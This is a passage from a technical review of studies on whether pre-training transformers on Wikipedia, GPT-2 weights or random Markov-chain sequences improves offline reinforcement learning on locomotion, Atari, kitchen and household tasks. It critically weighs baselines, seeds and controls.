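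There is a middle course between freezing everything and training everything. Shi and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves each pre-trained weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds a trainable correction:

W = W₀ + B · A

A and B are narrow matrices with few entries, so the correction can change the network only in a limited way. In their tests, this worked better than freezing the transformer completely, and better than training all of it, which tended to overfit. Reid and colleagues had trained the whole transformer, so their results may understate what the pre-trained weights can do.

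### Training time

On Walker2d, the Wikipedia network finished training in 43 minutes, while the Decision Transformer took 3 hours and 14 minutes, about four and a half times as long.

These times exclude the six hours of pre-training. With pre-training included, a single task takes 6 hours and 43 minutes, about twice as long as training from scratch. Since pre-training saves about two and a half hours per task, it reduces the total time from the third task onwards, assuming the others take about as long as Walker2d. Someone who downloads GPT-2 saves time from the first task.

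The two training times also came from different implementations. Reid, Yamada and Gu based their released code on the original Decision Transformer code, so the two programs have much in common, but training time depends on how efficiently a program runs as well as how quickly the model learns. If their program loaded data faster, for example, the time saved would look like a benefit of pre-training on Wikipedia. Counting updates to the weights would have avoided this problem. A speedup of four and a half times is probably too large to come entirely from programming differences, though it is hard to say how much of it does.

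### Stopping at the best score

Reid and colleagues stopped training at the best score, which can inflate a method's results considerably, as the 2023 re-run of the Decision Transformer showed. Some of the bias cancels out if both networks are treated the same way, but copying a baseline from another paper doesn't ensure that they were.

Reporting only the best scores can hide a benefit of pre-training as well as exaggerate one. In the kitchen simulation of Shi and colleagues, a robot arm has to move objects into place. When they averaged the scores from late in training, their language-model method led the Decision Transformer by about 12 points over the two full datasets. When they averaged each run's three best scores, the lead fell to less than 5 points, and the Decision Transformer was ahead on one of the two datasets. Its scores had been good but fell later in training. Pre-training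 helped mostly by preventing this decline, which the best scores don't show.

### An independent re-run

Shi and colleagues also re-ran the method of Reid and colleagues to compare it with their own. They used three seeds and averaged the scores from the last part of training. Their version had 125 million parameters, so it corresponds to GPT-2 rather than the small Wikipedia network. They also used different Atari recordings, which came from players whose training had stopped partway.

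On Atari, the method did worse than no pre-training. It scored 129.0 on Breakout against the Decision Transformer's 402.8, 7.6 against 28.9 on Qbert, and 98.1 against 116.1 on Pong. The spreads are again wide, but the Breakout gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, a much higher multiple than for any lead in the original table. Two other games, run with a tenth of the recordings, showed only small differences.

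This result counts against the claim that Wikipedia pre-training helps with Atari, but it may not have been a fair test. Shi and colleagues tuned the Decision Transformer's settings and then used the same ones for the pre-trained network, as Reid and colleagues said they had done. The learning rate they list for Breakout and Qbert is 0.001, the same rate at which the unfrozen GPT-2 had done badly on images. If the re-run used it, the learning rate may explain the failure better than the Wikipedia pre-training does. GPT-2's weights were not useless for these games, since with LoRA and more elaborate input layers the model scored 473.4 on Breakout, 79.0 on Qbert and 125.6 on Pong.

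The re-run partly supports the original claim about walking. With all the medium-grade recordings, the pre-trained network was well ahead on Hopper (75.4 against 60.9) but slightly behind on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The gains were much larger when Shi and colleagues kept only a small share of the recordings. The table shows averages over the three bodies, calculated from their scores. The last two columns show their own method, first with random weights in the transformer and then with GPT-2's.

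| Share of recordings used | Decision Transformer | Method of Reid and colleagues | Method of Shi and colleagues, random weights | Method of Shi and colleagues, GPT-2 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25.0 | 44.7 | 46.6 | 54.3 |
| 1% | 36.8 | 49.6 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| 10% | 56.4 | 60.1 | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| 100% | 57.9 | 61.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 |

Reid and colleagues' method beat the Decision Transformer by almost 20 points with 0.5% of the recordings, or roughly 5,000 steps, but by less than 4 points with all of them. This fits the scaling studies of text and code, in which pre-training mostly made up for a shortage of target data.

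The column for random weights makes the gain harder to credit to language. With 0.5% of the recordings, the network with no pre-training on text still beat the Decision Transformer by 21.6 points. Starting from GPT-2's weights added another 7.7 points. Across all the walking comparisons, about two-thirds of the improvement over the Decision Transformer came without pre-training, from the larger network, the deeper input layers and LoRA. The re-run of the method of Reid and colleagues also used a network about 17 times the size of the Decision Transformer, so some of its advantage with scarce data may not come from Wikipedia either. Testing this would require a network of the same size, trained in the same way from random weights.

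The Decision Transformer is also a weak baseline when recordings are scarce. Imitating the recorded actions without regard to reward averaged 50.8 with 1% of the data, slightly better than the 49.6 from Reid and colleagues' method. With all the recordings, three methods that estimate the value of actions averaged between 63.1 and 64.1, compared with its 61.6, and each used fewer than half a million parameters.

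### A structure shared by language and behaviour

Reid and colleagues attribute the gains to a structure that language and recorded behaviour share. Both are sequences in which order matters. A word depends mostly on the few words before it, but sometimes on a name or subject from much earlier. Similarly, an action depends on the current state and the last few movements, but also on the desired return, which influences every later step as a topic influences a paragraph. A network that has learned from text which earlier items to use and how to combine them would not have to relearn this from a limited number of recordings.

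Several of the findings fit this account. In the original comparison, the Wikipedia network did better at walking than a network of the same size without pre-training, so it must have gained something from its first phase of training. Removing the term that pulled inputs towards word vectors reduced performance only slightly, as expected if the benefit came from how the network handles sequences rather than from its vocabulary. Pre-training helped most where recordings were scarce. iGPT, which had learned from images unrolled into lines of pixels, failed. A picture has no order in time, and unrolling it separates each pixel from the ones directly above and below it, so the patterns iGPT learned might well be the wrong ones for behaviour.

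But all of this would also be true if pre-training had only made the weights easier to train. The explanation also leaves unclear which structure is shared, and none of these experiments removed the structure from the text while keeping everything else the same. If shared structure explains the gain, sequences with no order to learn should not help. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested this with randomly drawn symbols and found that they could match the gain from language.

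## Was it the language? Inspecting the network and replacing Wikipedia with random sequences

The re-run by Shi and colleagues did not include a network with GPT-2's design but random starting weights. In *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, Takagi (2022) had already tested such a network, along with GPT-2 and the image model iGPT, on the medium-grade recordings of the three simulated bodies.

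Takagi trained each network for 100,000 updates at the same learning rate. Takagi left out the two extra training terms that Reid and colleagues had used, so GPT-2 and the random network differed only in their starting weights. The table gives the best score from each run, averaged over two seeds.

| Body | GPT-2 | Random weights | iGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79.5 ± 1.3 | 67.7 ± 3.0 | 2.6 ± 0.3 |
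| HalfCheetah | 48.4 ± 0.0 | 48.6 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.1 |
| Walker2d | 71.2 ± 1.3 | 71.0 ± 0.5 | 4.3 ± 1.9 |

Pre-training on text added 11.8 points on Hopper and nothing on the other two bodies. Size does not explain the Hopper gain, because the much smaller Decision Transformer had scored 67.6 there in earlier work, almost the same as the random network. But Takagi did not try other learning rates, and the experiments on images had shown that a single rate can easily favor one kind of network.

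### What fine-tuning changed inside the networks

To find the source of the Hopper gain, Takagi compared each network before and after fine-tuning. He fed 100 samples of recorded play through every layer and checked whether the layer still arranged them in the same way. His measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let the rows of X be a layer's output vectors before fine-tuning and the rows of Y its outputs afterwards, with the averages subtracted. Then

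CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the samples keep their positions relative to one another, even if the whole arrangement has rotated, and close to 0 when the new arrangement has nothing in common with the old one.

GPT-2 and iGPT had low values in almost every layer, while the random network kept more of its original arrangement. So GPT-2 did not simply reuse the features it had learned from text.

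Takagi also estimated mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The vectors inside the random network carried more information about the inputs and the correct actions than those inside GPT-2, and iGPT's carried almost none. So GPT-2's higher score on Hopper does not seem to come from a better fit to the recordings. The estimate is rough, however, because it uses only 100 samples of vectors with hundreds of numbers each.

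The weights of both pre-trained networks had hardly changed, even though the layers' outputs had changed a lot. This can happen because each layer adds its result to a running total that passes to all later layers, so a small change near the input can alter everything after it. Takagi suggested that the unchanged weights might hold whatever GPT-2 had gained from text.

### Why the image model may have failed

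Takagi looked for the cause of iGPT's failure in its gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change each weight should make. To prevent sudden jumps, the training program shrinks the whole list whenever its length exceeds a limit, in this case 0.25:

g → g · 0.25 / ‖g‖

This is called gradient clipping. In iGPT, the first layer norm, a small part of the network, produced most of the gradient's length. Suppose its share has length 10 and another layer's share has length 0.1. Clipping multiplies both by 0.025, which leaves the other layer with only 0.0025.

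Takagi then trained iGPT for a quarter of the usual time, without clipping. It predicted the recorded actions much more accurately, but its walking barely improved. Clipping was probably part of the problem, but he did not find the main cause.

In both pre-trained networks, gradients from different samples often pointed in conflicting directions, more so than in the random network. Earlier research had linked such conflict to slower training, so the finding counts somewhat against the idea that pre-training on text helps only by making a network easier to train. However, Takagi measured the conflict at just one early point and on a small sample.

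### Hopper without the past

The Decision Transformer normally receives the last 20 steps of play. Takagi reduced this to one, so each network had to choose an action from only the current state and return-to-go. In his first run, GPT-2 scored 83.7 on Hopper, and the random network scored −0.2, about what random movement scores. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the two networks scored nearly the same.

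A second run gave the same result on Hopper, but this time the random network failed on Walker2d too. It averaged 35.6 there over the two runs with a spread of 33.5, so it scored about 69 in one run and 2 in the other. GPT-2 averaged 71.2.

Takagi next replaced one of the random network's 12 layers with the corresponding layer from GPT-2. With only the present step as input, replacing any layer except the second sped up learning on Hopper. The pattern was weaker on the other two bodies, though the second layer was again a poor choice.

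He also measured attention distance, the average number of positions back from which a layer draws information. A layer that puts half its attention on the current position and half on a position 10 places back has a distance of 5. After a tenth of the training, GPT-2's distances had hardly changed outside the first few layers, while the random network's had changed considerably.

From these results, Takagi proposed that pre-training on text had taught GPT-2 a way of using context, which it kept during fine-tuning and used to predict actions. He based most of the analysis on one seed and a few datasets, and wrote that others should check it with many more seeds.

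The test without past steps is weaker evidence for this than it may seem, because a skill at combining earlier steps can hardly help a network that receives only the present one. Hopper also does not require earlier steps. CQL, which estimates the value of actions, receives one state at a time too, and its small network averaged 68.2 on the same recordings in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A large network that scores −0.2 has therefore failed to train.

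A simpler explanation is that a 12-layer transformer sometimes fails to learn these tasks from ordinary random weights, and that pre-trained weights prevent this. This would also explain why almost any single layer of GPT-2 helped, since layers that process text differently may still share simpler properties, such as the typical size of their weights. Takagi did not test random weights with the same typical size as GPT-2's. Such weights had recovered much of the gain in the frozen experiments with bit strings and handwritten digits.

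The attention distances do not show whether GPT-2's pre-trained attention was useful, because its weights barely changed in fine-tuning and its attention would have stayed much the same either way.

### Building a language with nothing to say

If the gain came from learning to use context, pre-training on data with almost no context should not help. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested this by replacing Wikipedia with sequences from a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the previous one.

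A chain with three symbols, A, B and C, shows how this works. For each symbol, the program draws three random numbers, one for each symbol that could come next. It turns them into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(next = j | current = i) = exp(uᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(uᵢₖ)

Here uᵢⱼ is the random number for moving from symbol i to symbol j. Suppose the program draws 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for A. Their exponentials are 1.22, 2.46 and 1.65, which add up to 5.33, so the probability that B follows A is 2.46 / 5.33 = 0.46. Doing the same for B and C gives a complete table:

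| Current symbol | Random numbers | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.7, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

To produce a sequence, the program picks a starting symbol at random, say B, and draws the next one from B's row. It might draw A, then B from A's row, then C from B's row, which gives B, A, B, C. Each time it reaches B, it uses the same probabilities, whatever symbols came before.

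The actual chain had 100 symbols, and its patterns were very weak. If the random numbers lay between 0 and 1, as they did in the study's data for CQL, the most likely next symbol was at most 2.7 times as likely as the least likely one. A network that gave every symbol the same probability would have a loss of ln 100, or 4.61. A network that had learned the table perfectly would still have a loss of about 4.56.

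### Random sequences against Wikipedia

The researchers used the same small three-layer network as Reid and colleagues and fine-tuned it with the same settings for 100,000 updates. They pre-trained one version on Wikipedia for 80,000 updates and another on the Markov chain for 20,000. Only the Wikipedia version kept the two extra training terms, so the comparison, if anything, favored Wikipedia.

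They added a fourth body, Ant, to the original three, for a total of 12 datasets, and used 20 seeds for each. Their main results are final scores averaged over the last four tests of each run.

They also tried a sequence in which all 100 symbols were equally likely at every position, regardless of what came before, so there was nothing to learn except that the symbols were equally common. The table averages the study's results for the individual datasets within each grade of recording.

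| Recordings | No pre-training | Wikipedia | Independent symbols | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 | 65.5 |
| Medium-replay | 53.6 | 56.0 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Medium-expert | 84.5 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 93.6 |
| All 12 datasets | 67.7 | 69.9 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

Pre-training on the Markov chain improved the overall average by 5.9 points, and pre-training on Wikipedia improved it by 2.2. The spread across seeds suggests that chance could shift the difference between two of these averages by about 0.6 points, so Wikipedia's benefit is probably real but small, and the Markov chain clearly did better. The independent symbols did at least as well as Wikipedia, but it is less certain that they did better.

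No kind of pre-training made much difference on the medium recordings, the only grade that Takagi used. About half of Wikipedia's total gain came from one dataset, the medium-expert recordings of Hopper, where the average rose from 81.0 to 94.0.

The study also reports each run's best score, which allows a comparison with the original Wikipedia result. On the nine datasets that both studies used, Reid and colleagues had reported that pre-training on Wikipedia raised the small network's score from 74.7 to 78.3. In the new runs, which used more seeds, the score rose from 73.8 to 74.7, a gain of 0.9 points instead of 3.6.

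### Which properties of the sequences mattered

The researchers varied the chain to see whether making it more like language would help. They lengthened its memory and changed the number of symbols and the amount of pre-training. They also tried two other tasks. In one, the network only had to output the symbol it had just received. In the other, it had to replace each symbol with a fixed substitute, as in a simple cipher.

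| Pre-training | Average final score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia, 80,000 updates | 69.9 |
| Markov chain, 100 symbols, 20,000 updates | 73.6 |
| Next symbol depends on the last two | 73.0 |
| Next symbol depends on the last five | 71.8 |
| 10 symbols | 71.9 |
| 1,000 symbols | 74.0 |
| 100,000 symbols | 72.4 |
| 1,000 updates | 70.5 |
| 40,000 updates | 74.4 |
| Copying the current symbol | 70.0 |
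| Replacing each symbol with its partner | 70.4 |

Every version of the random sequences worked better than no pre-training, and copying a symbol worked as well as Wikipedia. The chain also matched Wikipedia after 1,000 updates, compared with Wikipedia's 80,000. A larger vocabulary helped slightly, but only up to 1,000 symbols.

The result for longer memory is harder to interpret. With 100 symbols, there are 10 billion possible histories of five symbols, but the pre-training data was about the size of the Wikipedia collection, or roughly 100 million symbols. If each history had its own random probabilities, most would never have appeared and few would have appeared twice, so the network could not have learned which symbol tends to follow each one. The data would have been almost indistinguishable from independent symbols, and the scores were close, at 71.8 and 71.3. This version shows that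 unlearnable dependencies don't help, but it provides little evidence about the learnable long-range patterns in real text.

The researchers also changed how predictable the chain was by dividing the random numbers by a "temperature" before applying the softmax formula. In the three-symbol example, a temperature of 0.1 turns A's numbers into 2, 9 and 5, so B follows A about 98% of the time. A very high temperature makes all the symbols almost equally likely. Average scores stayed between 71.7 and 73.6 as the temperature went from 0.01 to 100, with the highest score at a temperature of 1.

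These results count strongly against a linguistic explanation of the gain from Wikipedia. The random sequences had no facts, grammar, topics or long-range dependencies, and a vocabulary of 10 symbols was enough. Because they gave a larger gain than Wikipedia, the Wikipedia result is no longer evidence that language and behavior share a useful structure. The two may still help for different reasons, since different kinds of pre-training could improve a network in different ways.

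Structure may still matter a little. The chain scored 2.3 points higher than independent symbols, mostly because of the medium-expert recordings. On medium-replay, the two scored almost the same.

### The same amount of training

Pre-training gives a model extra updates, so the researchers also trained the plain Decision Transformer for longer, in a separate set of runs. Its average rose from 67.2 to 69.1 with 20,000 more updates and to 70.7 with 80,000 more.

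The Wikipedia network had scored 69.9 after the same total of 180,000 updates. Someone with no pre-trained network could therefore have done as well by training on the walking recordings for longer. The chain kept its advantage, scoring 73.6 after 120,000 updates in total, compared with 69.1 for the Decision Transformer.

The from-scratch network had evidently not finished learning when the main comparison stopped, so some of the gain from pre-training was a head start. But when the researchers extended the runs to 180,000 updates, the network pre-trained on the chain usually stayed ahead.

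They also counted how many fine-tuning updates each network needed to reach 90% of the Decision Transformer's final score. This is a fairer measure than the training times of Reid and colleagues. The averages were 14,100 updates without pre-training, 13,200 with Wikipedia and 9,600 with the chain.

Reid and colleagues had reported that the Wikipedia network trained about four and a half times as fast as the Decision Transformer on the Walker2d body. In the new study, it needed more updates than the Decision Transformer at all three grades, including 9,500 against 9,000 on the medium recordings. The two studies used different finishing points, but the new figures suggest that much of the original speedup came from something other than faster learning.

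Pre-training on random data from the chain was also faster, taking about 33 minutes on two graphics processors, compared with 16 hours and 45 minutes for Wikipedia. Most of the speedup per update came from the small vocabulary, because the network had to compute probabilities for only 100 symbols instead of tens of thousands of tokens. Fine-tuning was faster too, because the chain version did not use the extra language terms.

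### A gain without a transformer

The researchers then tried synthetic pre-training with CQL, which uses small networks with two hidden layers and no attention. These networks receive one step at a time, so a learned way of using context could not help them.

CQL's networks take vectors of numbers, so the pre-training data had to take that form too. The program invented a world with 100 states and 100 actions and gave each a fixed random vector of the length that the simulated robot uses. Random tables, built in the same way as the Markov chain, determined which action to take in each state and which state came next. The network received a state and an action and had to predict the next state:

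loss = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

where s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state and f the network's prediction. After 100,000 updates, which took about four minutes, the researchers trained the network on real recordings as usual.

Pre-training raised the average score from 78.0 to 84.9. The average reached 85.6 with 1,000 states and actions, and 80.8 after only 1,000 pre-training updates. Training plain CQL for another 100,000 updates instead did not improve the score, so the gain did not come just from more training.

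About 70% of the gain came from two medium-expert datasets. HalfCheetah rose from 35.9 to 63.1 and Hopper from 59.3 to 90.2. Most other scores changed by a few points at most. The researchers pre-trained with a single seed and varied the seed only in later training, so the spread they report doesn't include variation between pre-training runs.

States and actions drawn independently worked almost as well, with an average of 83.7. This is surprising because such data contains almost nothing to predict. The network minimizes squared error by predicting the average of all the states that followed a given state and action. If the next state is random, that average is nearly the same for every pair, so the network learns to give almost the same output whatever its input.

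It is hard to see what this could teach a model about walking. The researchers suspect that pre-training makes later training smoother, but they did not test that directly.

They compared the Decision Transformer's weights before and after fine-tuning, for five kinds of pre-training. As Takagi had found, pre-trained weights changed less than random ones. But among the pre-trained networks, those whose weights changed more tended to score higher. The chain version changed most and scored highest, while the Wikipedia version changed least and scored lowest. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but this is the opposite of what one would expect if pre-training helped because the weights retained information from text.

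### GPT-2 with low-rank adapters

All of this evidence on random sequences comes from small networks. A better language model might help more, and Shi and colleagues argue that it does. Their method, LaMo (Language Models for Motion Control), starts from GPT-2, freezes its weights and adds small trainable corrections called low-rank adapters (LoRA).

LoRA greatly reduces the number of trainable weights. Each adapted attention matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries. For each one, LoRA with a rank of 16 adds a 768 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 768 matrix, which together have 24,576 entries. Adapting three matrices in each of GPT-2's 12 layers therefore means training about 885,000 weights, or 0.7% of the transformer. The new input and output layers bring the total to 3.5 million.

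Because the original weights stay in place, what GPT-2 learned from text can influence the results more than when fine-tuning can overwrite it. To test whether the quality of that learning mattered, Shi and colleagues trained two more networks of GPT-2's design, one on ordinary Wikipedia text for 100,000 updates and the other on the same text with its words in random order.

Each network had to continue a short greeting. The one trained on ordinary text produced a passage in the style of an encyclopedia, while the one trained on shuffled text produced a string of commas and common words such as "the", "of" and "on". The second network had learned which words are frequent, but not how they fit together.

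The networks trained on ordinary and shuffled Wikipedia were both competitive with the Decision Transformer on the control tasks, but both fell short of GPT-2 on some of them. Shi and colleagues concluded that greater language ability helps. However, GPT-2 had also trained on much more text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of word order. Comparing the two Wikipedia networks with each other would, but their discussion doesn't do this. The network trained on shuffled text was still competitive, which agrees with the results for random symbols.

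On the walking tasks, LaMo with random weights in the frozen transformer had given about two-thirds of the improvement. The result was similar on nine tests in which a robot arm moves kitchen objects or reaches for a target, with rewards only for success. The Decision Transformer's average score was 23.3, compared with 31.6 for LaMo with random weights and 36.7 for LaMo with GPT-2's weights.

The remaining 5.1 points are the best evidence in these experiments that GPT-2's weights contribute something. The weights helped most on the reaching task. With 30% of the recordings, for example, LaMo scored 31.2 with GPT-2's weights and 20.2 with random ones. In the kitchen tests, random weights scored higher in one of the six, 56.8 to 50.6. Each figure comes from three seeds, so single results like these could easily change.

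This comparison also lacks a version pre-trained on random sequences. GPT-2's weights may have helped because they encode something about language, or because any pre-training makes frozen layers work better than random weights do. Training a network of GPT-2's size on the Markov chain and then adding the same adapters would help distinguish these explanations.

The method used to adapt GPT-2 matters too. Shi and colleagues tested Reid and colleagues' approach on Ant with 10%, 1% and 0.5% of the recordings. It averaged 69.2, compared with 80.5 for the Decision Transformer and 88.1 for LaMo. Its large benefit with scarce data on the other three bodies did not extend to Ant.

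### What remains untested on Atari

LaMo's results on Atari are more favorable to pre-training than the original Wikipedia scores. With all the recordings, LaMo averaged 226.0 over Breakout, Qbert and Pong, against 182.6 for the Decision Transformer. With a tenth of them, it averaged 105.1, about twice the Decision Transformer's 52.7. The table gives the results with a tenth of the recordings, including those for a version of LaMo that uses the image model iGPT instead of GPT-2.

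| Game | LaMo with GPT-2 | LaMo with iGPT | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 136.9 ± 91.1 | 57.7 ± 56.1 | 45.0 ± 18.6 |
| Qbert | 63.6 ± 17.2 | 22.5 ± 13.7 | 26.1 ± 14.3 |
| Pong | 114.8 ± 8.8 | 0.7 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 19.7 |
| Freeway | 83.0 ± 1.7 | not reported | 70.1 ± 4.0 |
| Asterix | 2.8 ± 1.0 | not reported | 0.7 ± 0.7 |

With three seeds, the 92-point lead in Breakout is less than twice its standard error and could be chance. The leads in Qbert and Freeway are more convincing, at about three and five times their standard errors, respectively. CQL still scored higher than LaMo in Freeway (101.2) and Asterix (4.3).

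As with walking, LaMo's lead over the Decision Transformer does not measure the effect of language alone. The comparison with iGPT is better controlled, because both versions used the same method. It suggests that the choice of pre-training data matters on Atari, at least in Qbert and Pong. But iGPT differs in design as well as training data, and Takagi's work on its gradients shows that it can be unusually hard to fine-tune.

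The most useful controls are missing for Atari. Shi and colleagues reported LaMo with random weights only for walking, the kitchen and reaching, and *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* has no Atari experiments. If random weights accounted for two-thirds of LaMo's improvement on Atari, as they did for walking, GPT-2's pre-training would be responsible for about 17 of the 52 points gained with a tenth of the recordings, and pre-training on random symbols might produce some of those 17 too.

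## Language models as players: instructions, manuals and unfamiliar games

The networks trained on Wikipedia had no way to use the information about games in their training text. Other agents receive text, such as an instruction, a description of a room or a game's manual. Training on language may help these agents simply by teaching them what the words mean. To test this, an experimenter has to remove the meaning of the words and leave the rest of the set-up unchanged.

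### An Atari game played to written orders

*Pretraining for Language-Conditioned Imitation with Transformers* (Putterman, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Frostbite to test instruction following. The player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. People at a keyboard tried to carry out several hundred written tasks, from not moving at all to spending as much time as possible on the fourth floe. This produced 5 million steps of play, each labelled with its instruction. After each attempt by the trained network, a program reads the game's memory and gives a score between 0 and 1.

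The network was a Decision Transformer, changed only to take the words of the instruction in place of the desired return. The word vectors started out random, so the network learned what "floe" or "jump" meant only from the recordings.

Only the comparison network used language pre-training. Google's language model BERT turned the instruction into vectors, and a simpler network without attention combined them with the screen. This generally scored lower than the transformer, which had learned its words from scratch. The result gives no sign that BERT's knowledge helped, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was useless, because the two networks also differ in design. The paper lists language pre-training as something it investigated, but all its pre-training results come from pre-training on recorded play.

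Pre-training on recorded play did help. Putterman and colleagues removed the instructions from the recordings of 200 tasks, trained the network to predict the players' actions, and then fine-tuned it on a small labelled set. Reusing only the image-processing layers raised scores on the hard tasks by 181%, and reusing the transformer as well doubled them again. No score can exceed 1, so the network trained from scratch must have scored below about 0.18, a low base for percentage gains. The unlabelled play came from Frostbite itself, so it was about as closely related to the target task as data can be.

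### Household tasks in words and in code numbers

*Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test of language pre-training. It uses VirtualHome, a simulated home in which an agent walks around, opens cupboards and moves objects. Each goal is a simple sentence, such as "put two apples inside the fridge". The agent also receives a list of the objects it can see and a written record of its past actions.

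The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 20,000 demonstrations from a planning program that had access to information hidden from the agent. They then tested the model on familiar kinds of task and on new combinations. For instance, one test goal was to put a plate in a fridge, which was never a training goal, although plates and fridges had each appeared in other training goals. An attempt succeeded if the agent completed the whole goal within 70 steps.

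They report a 43.6% improvement over the baselines on the new combinations. None of those baselines was a transformer, so the figure reflects both pre-training and the change of network. Their later tests separate these two effects. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Version of the network | Familiar tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 weights, fine-tuned | 87.6 | 58.2 |
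| Random weights, fully trained | 90.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-2 weights, frozen | 51.2 | 17.0 |
| GPT-2 weights, with goal, history and observation each averaged into one vector | 74.0 | 2.0 |

GPT-2's weights added 11.2 points on the new combinations and nothing on familiar tasks. If the reported 43.6% gain is also in percentage points, pre-training on text accounts for about a quarter of it. Giving the network its inputs as a sequence mattered far more. Without this, success on new combinations fell almost to zero. Freezing the weights seriously hurt performance, as it had with images and simulated walking.

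Li and colleagues used a single learning rate, 0.00001, which is low and better suited to adjusting a trained network than to training one from scratch. Using a single rate had also produced misleading results in the first study of GPT-2 on images. But the random network did slightly better than GPT-2 on familiar tasks, so it had clearly learned from the demonstrations. The five seeds seem to have varied the test tasks but not the training runs, so it is unclear how much retraining both networks would change the 11.2-point figure.

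They then tested whether the inputs had to be in words. In one version, they scrambled GPT-2's vocabulary, consistently replacing each word with a different one, so "Put one fork on the table" became "brought wise character trees fine yet". In the other, they replaced each word with a code number and gave the network a new, untrained table of vectors for the codes. Both versions keep word order and repetition but remove the words' meanings. The scores are for the new combinations.

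| Demonstrations | Ordinary words | Scrambled vocabulary | Code numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 18.6 | 18.0 |
| 1,000 | 26.8 | 27.0 | 18.8 |
| 5,000 | 46.0 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| 10,000 | 58.2 | 55.8 | 54.6 |
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 57.8 |

With all 20,000 demonstrations, the three versions did equally well. GPT-2 with scrambled words scored 58.8, while the random network with ordinary words scored 47.0. The benefit of GPT-2's weights therefore did not depend on familiar words such as "plate" or "fridge". Ordinary words helped somewhat when there were fewer demonstrations, but not consistently. They were about 4 points ahead at 500 demonstrations and level with the scrambled vocabulary at 1,000.

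A second environment, a small grid world called BabyAI, gave a similar result. Li and colleagues compared written descriptions of the grid with features from an image-processing network. With 10,000 demonstrations, both versions succeeded almost every time. On the task of putting one object next to another, the written version succeeded in 93.0% of attempts with 500 demonstrations, and the image-feature version in 53.6%. With 100 demonstrations, the written version did worse, at 11.1% against 17.9%.

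A network trained on text did better at combining familiar parts in new ways, even when its inputs meant nothing as English. This is closer to distant transfer than anything in Frostbite. GPT-2 may have learned something from language about how sequences fit together, but its pre-trained weights may also have been an easier starting point for training. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the study has no network pre-trained on random symbols for comparison. LaMo's results on robot arms lack the same comparison.

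### Rewards taken from a manual

Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Read and Reap the Rewards*, used text in a much more direct way. Their system, Read and Reward, takes the manual that came with an Atari game and works out which objects the player should touch. It has four steps:

1. A language model that copies answers out of a given text searches the manual. It looks for the aim of the game and for what happens when the player hits each of ten important objects, such as a ghost.
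2. A larger model receives these answers, together with the question of whether a player who wants to win should hit a ghost. A program compares the scores the model gives to "yes" and "no".
3. During play, another program tracks the objects on the screen. Whenever the player's figure touches one, the program adds 5 to the reward for a "yes" or subtracts 5 for a "no".
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns from the game's own points plus these extra rewards.

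The network that plays the game starts untrained, with no weights from the language models, and never receives the manual. The text affects it only through a reward of plus or minus 5, so if a manual recommended touching ghosts, the agent would learn to chase them. The manual helps because it contains information about the game, which makes this a use of relevant text rather than distant transfer.

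The system was most useful when the game gave little feedback. In three games, Wu and colleagues withheld all points until the end, so the agent could not link them to particular moves. The table shows final scores for a simple learning method, A2C, and a more advanced one, Agent57.

| Game | A2C | A2C with manual | Agent57 | Agent57 with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −23 | −5 | −23 | 0 |
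| Ms. Pac-Man | 452 | 580 | 708 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 2 | 14 | 2 | 38 |

In a repeat with three seeds, A2C's lead in Ms. Pac-Man fell to 68 points, only 1.3 times its standard error. A third method, R2D1, gained about 1,000 points in the same game, far more than noise would explain. The repeat also lists a score of −4.5 for A2C with the manual in Breakout, which is probably an error because players cannot lose points in that game.

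When the games no longer delayed points, the manual stopped raising final scores, though the researchers say it still sped up training by a factor of up to 112. That figure is doubtful. The table behind it is labelled as coming from the games with delayed points, and the factor of 112 is for Breakout, where the unaided agent had learned almost nothing and so was easy to overtake.

The agents given the manual also had other help. In every game except Skiing, the tracking program read the objects' positions from the game's memory, which the unaided agents could not do. Some of the improvement may come from a frequent signal about contact with objects. Giving the same agent random yes and no answers would show how much the manual's advice adds. Replacing the official manual with a few lines from Wikipedia did not change the scores, because both texts led to much the same answers.

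### What text and images added to Gato

DeepMind's Gato uses one network for both text and control. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained this transformer of 1.2 billion parameters on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling robot arms, writing captions and holding conversations. (The lead author, Scott Reed, is not the Reid of the Wikipedia study.) Gato converts all its data into one stream of tokens and predicts the next word or action. About 85% of the training sequences came from control tasks and the rest from text and images.

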